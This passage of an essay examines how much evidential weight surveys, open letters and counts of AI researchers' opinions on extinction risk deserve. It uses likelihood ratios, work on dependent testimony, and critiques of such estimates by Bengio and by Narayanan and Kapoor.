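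A majority can mislead even within one group. If 75 of the hundred unengaged researchers dismissed the risk, instead of 80, their answers would favour high risk by about 2 to 1. This is because, in this example, most unengaged researchers dismiss the risk whether or not it is high, and 75 is the number we would expect to dismiss it if it were high.

Nobody knows to within five percentage points how often such researchers would dismiss the risk in either case. So even if a hundred quick answers contained a little information, we couldn't tell whether it was evidence for or against the risk. The engaged researchers' figures are also invented, but their two probabilities are further apart, so a small error in either would matter less.

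Our own researcher typed 5 rather than dismissing the risk. How much weight her answer deserves depends on how much more often people in her position would type 5 if the risk were low than if it were high. If people type 5 simply to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", they might do so about equally often in both cases. We would then have no reason to move our own estimate towards 5%, whether we started at 0.1% or at 40%.

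### When many people share one opinion

The calculation for the hundred researchers assumed that they answered independently. Goldman gives the opposite example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but once we know what he thinks, we learn nothing more by asking them.

Goldman shows why with a little algebra. Suppose Xavier and Yvonne both dismiss the risk. The likelihood ratio for the two dismissals together is Xavier's own ratio multiplied by this fraction:

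P(Yvonne dismisses, given that Xavier does and the risk is low) / P(Yvonne dismisses, given that Xavier does and the risk is high)

If Yvonne always copies Xavier, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if she follows him 80% or 40% of the time, as long as she is just as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector".

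Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that a second opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the first, even if neither person copied the other. In Barnett's example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from how they move their heads, while millions of other people tell it from how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions all judge it male. An onlooker should think the two sexes equally likely, because the millions all used the same method on the same chicken and were certain to agree.

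Attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of the one asked, could make a large count little more informative than a small one. If thousands of researchers who have never met are asked how likely extinction is, and each instead answers whether it sounds like science fiction, we learn only how far-fetched the idea sounds to people with their background. We could have learned that by asking a few of them.

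The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whom Barnett quotes, wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Jennifer Lackey has challenged the usual version of this principle. In Barnett's account, she distinguishes people who parrot an opinion from people who rely on someone else's opinion but think critically about it. If Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but checks it first, his agreement should count for something.

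Barnett accepts this and explains it by saying that Chad's agreement was no longer certain in advance. He supposes that Chad has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake Beth makes. Chad is then certain to agree with her if she is right and 50% likely to agree if she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If Beth is right five times out of six, his agreement raises the odds in favour of her answer from 5:1 to 10:1.

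A researcher who took her view from Russell, or from one of his critics, could still add something to the count if she checked the argument for mistakes and had some chance of finding them. Someone who repeats a colleague's opinion from lunch adds very little. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey's examples show that a follower's opinion can count when the follower has chosen carefully whom to follow. But a respondent who has never studied the arguments isn't well placed to judge which of the people who have studied them are more trustworthy.

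Most opinions fall somewhere between independence and copying. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much dependence costs. In the simplest case, n people make estimates with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance only by

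n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which is therefore the number of independent people that the group is worth.

If r is 0.2, a hundred people count as 100/20.8, or about 5. Asking more people hardly raises that number, because the formula never gives more than 1/r. A million people would still count as about 5. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice, reduces a hundred people to about 50.

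We can apply this to the invented researchers by treating their hundred answers as about five answers with the same split. The combined weight of their answers then shrinks from 2 to 1 in favour of low risk to about 1.03 to 1. This scaling is approximate because the formula is for numerical estimates, and these researchers either dismiss the risk or don't.

| Answers | If people answer independently | If r = 0.2 |
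|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 unengaged researchers dismiss the risk | 2.0 to 1 for low risk | 1.03 to 1 for low risk |
| 7 of 10 engaged researchers dismiss it | 6.3 to 1 for low risk | 1.9 to 1 for low risk |
| 4 of 10 engaged researchers dismiss it | 6.8 to 1 for high risk | 2.0 to 1 for high risk |

The engaged researchers' views also lose much of their weight, and they may be less independent than the others' because the number of books and essays on the subject is limited and people who work on it often know each other. If r were 0.5 for them, the 6.3 to 1 ratio would shrink to about 1.4 to 1.

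### Signing one sentence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of AI researchers and other well-known people signed it, including the heads of leading AI companies.

Some of the signatories had studied the subject for years, but others could have read one sentence, found it reasonable and signed within a minute. Such a signature from someone who has never studied the arguments is a snap judgment, just as a quick dismissal would be. In the invented example, a quick expression of worry counts for slightly more than a quick dismissal (1.25 to 1 compared with 1.07 to 1), but only because worry is rarer there. With other figures, it could count for less.

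A signature also reveals less than a survey answer about what the person believes. Someone could sign the statement whether they put the risk of human extinction at 50% or at 0.5%, if they think even 0.5% is far too high. Anyone who signed after publication could see Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous researchers in the field, at the top of the list, so later signatures were probably not independent of theirs.

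A list of signatures also leaves out the people who declined. Suppose 25 unengaged researchers sign an open letter, and researchers like them sign as often as they express worry in the example. If the organisers asked 100 people, the result favours high risk by about 2 to 1. If they asked 125, the same 25 names favour low risk by about 2.4 to 1. Readers seldom know how many people the organisers asked, and most of the researchers whose names are missing may never have seen the letter.

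It can also be hard to tell whether someone studied the subject before or after signing. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio (2023) recalls signing an earlier letter that year calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He then describes reading more about AI safety and concluding that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. He had read a draft of a book by Russell about four years before signing, so his signature wasn't a snap judgment. But someone who had read nothing on the subject could have signed the same letter.

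### Reasons to answer that aren't evidence

Bengio also explains why the book hadn't changed his course. He understood Russell's arguments intellectually but hadn't absorbed what they meant for his own career. Like many colleagues, he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He now thinks people who see themselves as doing good find it painful to consider that their work might be destructive, and tend to take comfort in reassuring arguments.

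This is one man's account of a view he has since given up, and people may be quick to explain their old opinions by psychology and their new ones by evidence. Bengio did have new evidence, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were much better than he had expected, and he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He admits that biases probably still affect his thinking, and writes that his 20-month-old grandchild is often on his mind. Love for the child could make him take a real danger seriously, but it could also make an unlikely danger seem more likely than it is.

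His case also shows that studying the arguments doesn't remove the pressure to reach a comfortable conclusion. He had read one of the main books on the subject and still set the problem aside.

Other pressures lead towards alarm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who doubt that anyone can estimate the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues constantly reinforce this belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can easily imagine it going terribly wrong. They add that among people who work on AI safety, naming a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

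Goldman gives a medical example of how much interests can matter. A 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that half of all the drugs were bad and that both kinds of sponsor tested similar ones. Then the company-sponsored reports must have avoided an unfavourable conclusion for at least 90% of the bad drugs, so a reassuring report from a company is at most about 1.1 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one. For the nonprofits, this likelihood ratio could be as high as 4. But companies may have tested better drugs, which would explain part of the difference.

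Pressure to give a particular answer makes only that answer less informative. Suppose half of the engaged researchers in the invented example would dismiss the risk whatever they had read, because their jobs depend on dismissing it, while the other half answer as before. The probability of a dismissal is then 0.85 if the risk is low and 0.70 if it is high, so the ratio for a dismissal falls from 1.75 to about 1.2. The ratio for an expression of worry stays at 2, because only researchers free of the pressure express worry. If half of the group felt bound to express worry instead, an expression of worry would lose most of its weight, while a dismissal would keep its full weight.

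When a researcher at an AI company says the risk is serious, or someone who has spent years among people worried about AI says it isn't, their answers may count for more than the opposite answers would. But it isn't always obvious which answer serves a person's interests. An AI company's chief executive might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to make the company's products sound powerful.

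### Should every researcher count the same?

Most opinion counts give each person one vote, and there is a decent argument for this. Someone who has trained networks for ten years may have learned something about how they fail that she can't put into words, just as the neonatal nurses couldn't say what they had noticed. If we ignore her because she hasn't read Russell, we lose that knowledge. Counting everyone equally also means nobody has to decide whose opinion is good enough, a decision people could easily make in favor of their own side.

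The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman a more general defence of counting expert opinions. If we know nothing about how experts influence each other, he argued, we should assume that their opinions are independent, and can then count them. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from the same third parties. This seems true of machine learning researchers, who read many of the same papers and see the same headlines.

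The argument from unspoken knowledge is better but incomplete. We trust the nurses because blood tests showed that they were right. Our researcher's unspoken knowledge about training is probably real too, but it bears on only one or two of the five judgments behind a probability of extinction. A survey would make better use of it by asking her how often a certain kind of fault survives testing, separately from any guess about what governments will do.

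Philosophers have had a similar dispute about themselves. They often test a theory by imagining a case, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, and considering what seems right. When experiments suggested that irrelevant details influence such intuitions, some philosophers replied that professionals like them have better intuitions than the people in the experiments. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, looked at several ways philosophers might have acquired better intuitions and found no good reason to believe they had.

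Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested professional philosophers directly. According to *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, they found in 2012 that the order in which people read two moral dilemmas affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's. But Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status of Philosophical Expertise*, argues that studies of other professions that get poor feedback can't show that philosophers lack expertise. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* offers a partial defence of that expertise by defining more precisely what philosophers are experts in.

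Both sides have to show that the training produces the particular skill, and defenders of equal counting haven't shown that training in machine learning does. But the 2012 result should also worry anyone who would count only engaged researchers. Professional philosophers had probably thought about trolley problems far more than most survey respondents have thought about extinction, and question order still affected the philosophers' answers.

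### Counting only those who have studied the arguments

The main support for this position comes from Goldman, who points out that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he writes, a layperson still wouldn't have to believe the creationists. In the invented example, the ten engaged researchers outweighed the hundred others because their answers depended more on the truth.

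People who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to study it, which can reverse what a count implies. Suppose that if every researcher studied the arguments, the probability of dismissing the risk would be 0.70 if the risk is low and 0.40 if it is high. Suppose also that researchers who would end up worried are four times as likely to study the arguments as those who would end up dismissing the risk. Among researchers who do study them, the probability of dismissal falls to about 0.37 if the risk is low and 0.14 if it is high. Four dismissals out of ten would favour high risk by 6.8 to 1 if everyone studied the arguments, but they favour low risk by about 7 to 1 when the worried are more likely to study them.

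The factor of four is invented. The true factor could be larger or smaller, and could even be below one if many people study the arguments in order to refute them. Until someone measures it, a count of engaged researchers could mislead us badly. Engaged researchers also disagree widely, which is another reason not to expect much from a count. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the worried participants differed by a factor of more than a hundred after weeks of study.

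Someone also has to decide whose judgments to count. Counting only people who agree that the problem is serious would make the result worthless. A fairer test would be whether people can state the best argument on each side, which both groups in that collaboration could do. Even this test might exclude a researcher who sensibly stopped reading an argument after finding a fatal mistake in the first few pages.

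Engaged researchers can give reasons for their views, which is an advantage of counting them that doesn't depend on any of these figures. A reader can check whether an argument works without knowing how many people accept it or why those people began reading about it. After that, the researcher's vote should count for less than before, because part of its value as evidence came from the argument behind it.

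### Giving the numbers no weight

Narayanan and Kapoor would give these estimates no weight in public policy, although they don't object to them as an academic exercise. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is to rely on a forecaster's personal judgment, and they describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

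Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record wouldn't help much, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the squared-error score. Combining many people's estimates doesn't solve the problem either if those people share the same biases, so Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply report what researchers say.

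This seems right about snap judgments, and the likelihood ratios support much the same conclusion. It is less convincing about considered judgments. An unreliable 10% estimate may still depend partly on the evidence, and the ratio is exactly 1 only if the person would have given the same estimate whatever the evidence. They also said in 2024 that anyone who does use the estimates should prefer those of practised forecasters to those of AI experts, but the forecasting tournament's results later showed that the experts had been less wrong about AI progress.

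Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why estimates might be too high, but set aside the reasons they might be too low. They defend this by saying that people who want governments to restrict AI have to justify the restrictions. That is a reasonable rule for political debate, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. One reader objected under the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

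Anyone who adopts their position also has to apply it to reassuring answers, so a government that ignores researchers who typed 40 without much thought can't cite those who typed 0 with just as little.
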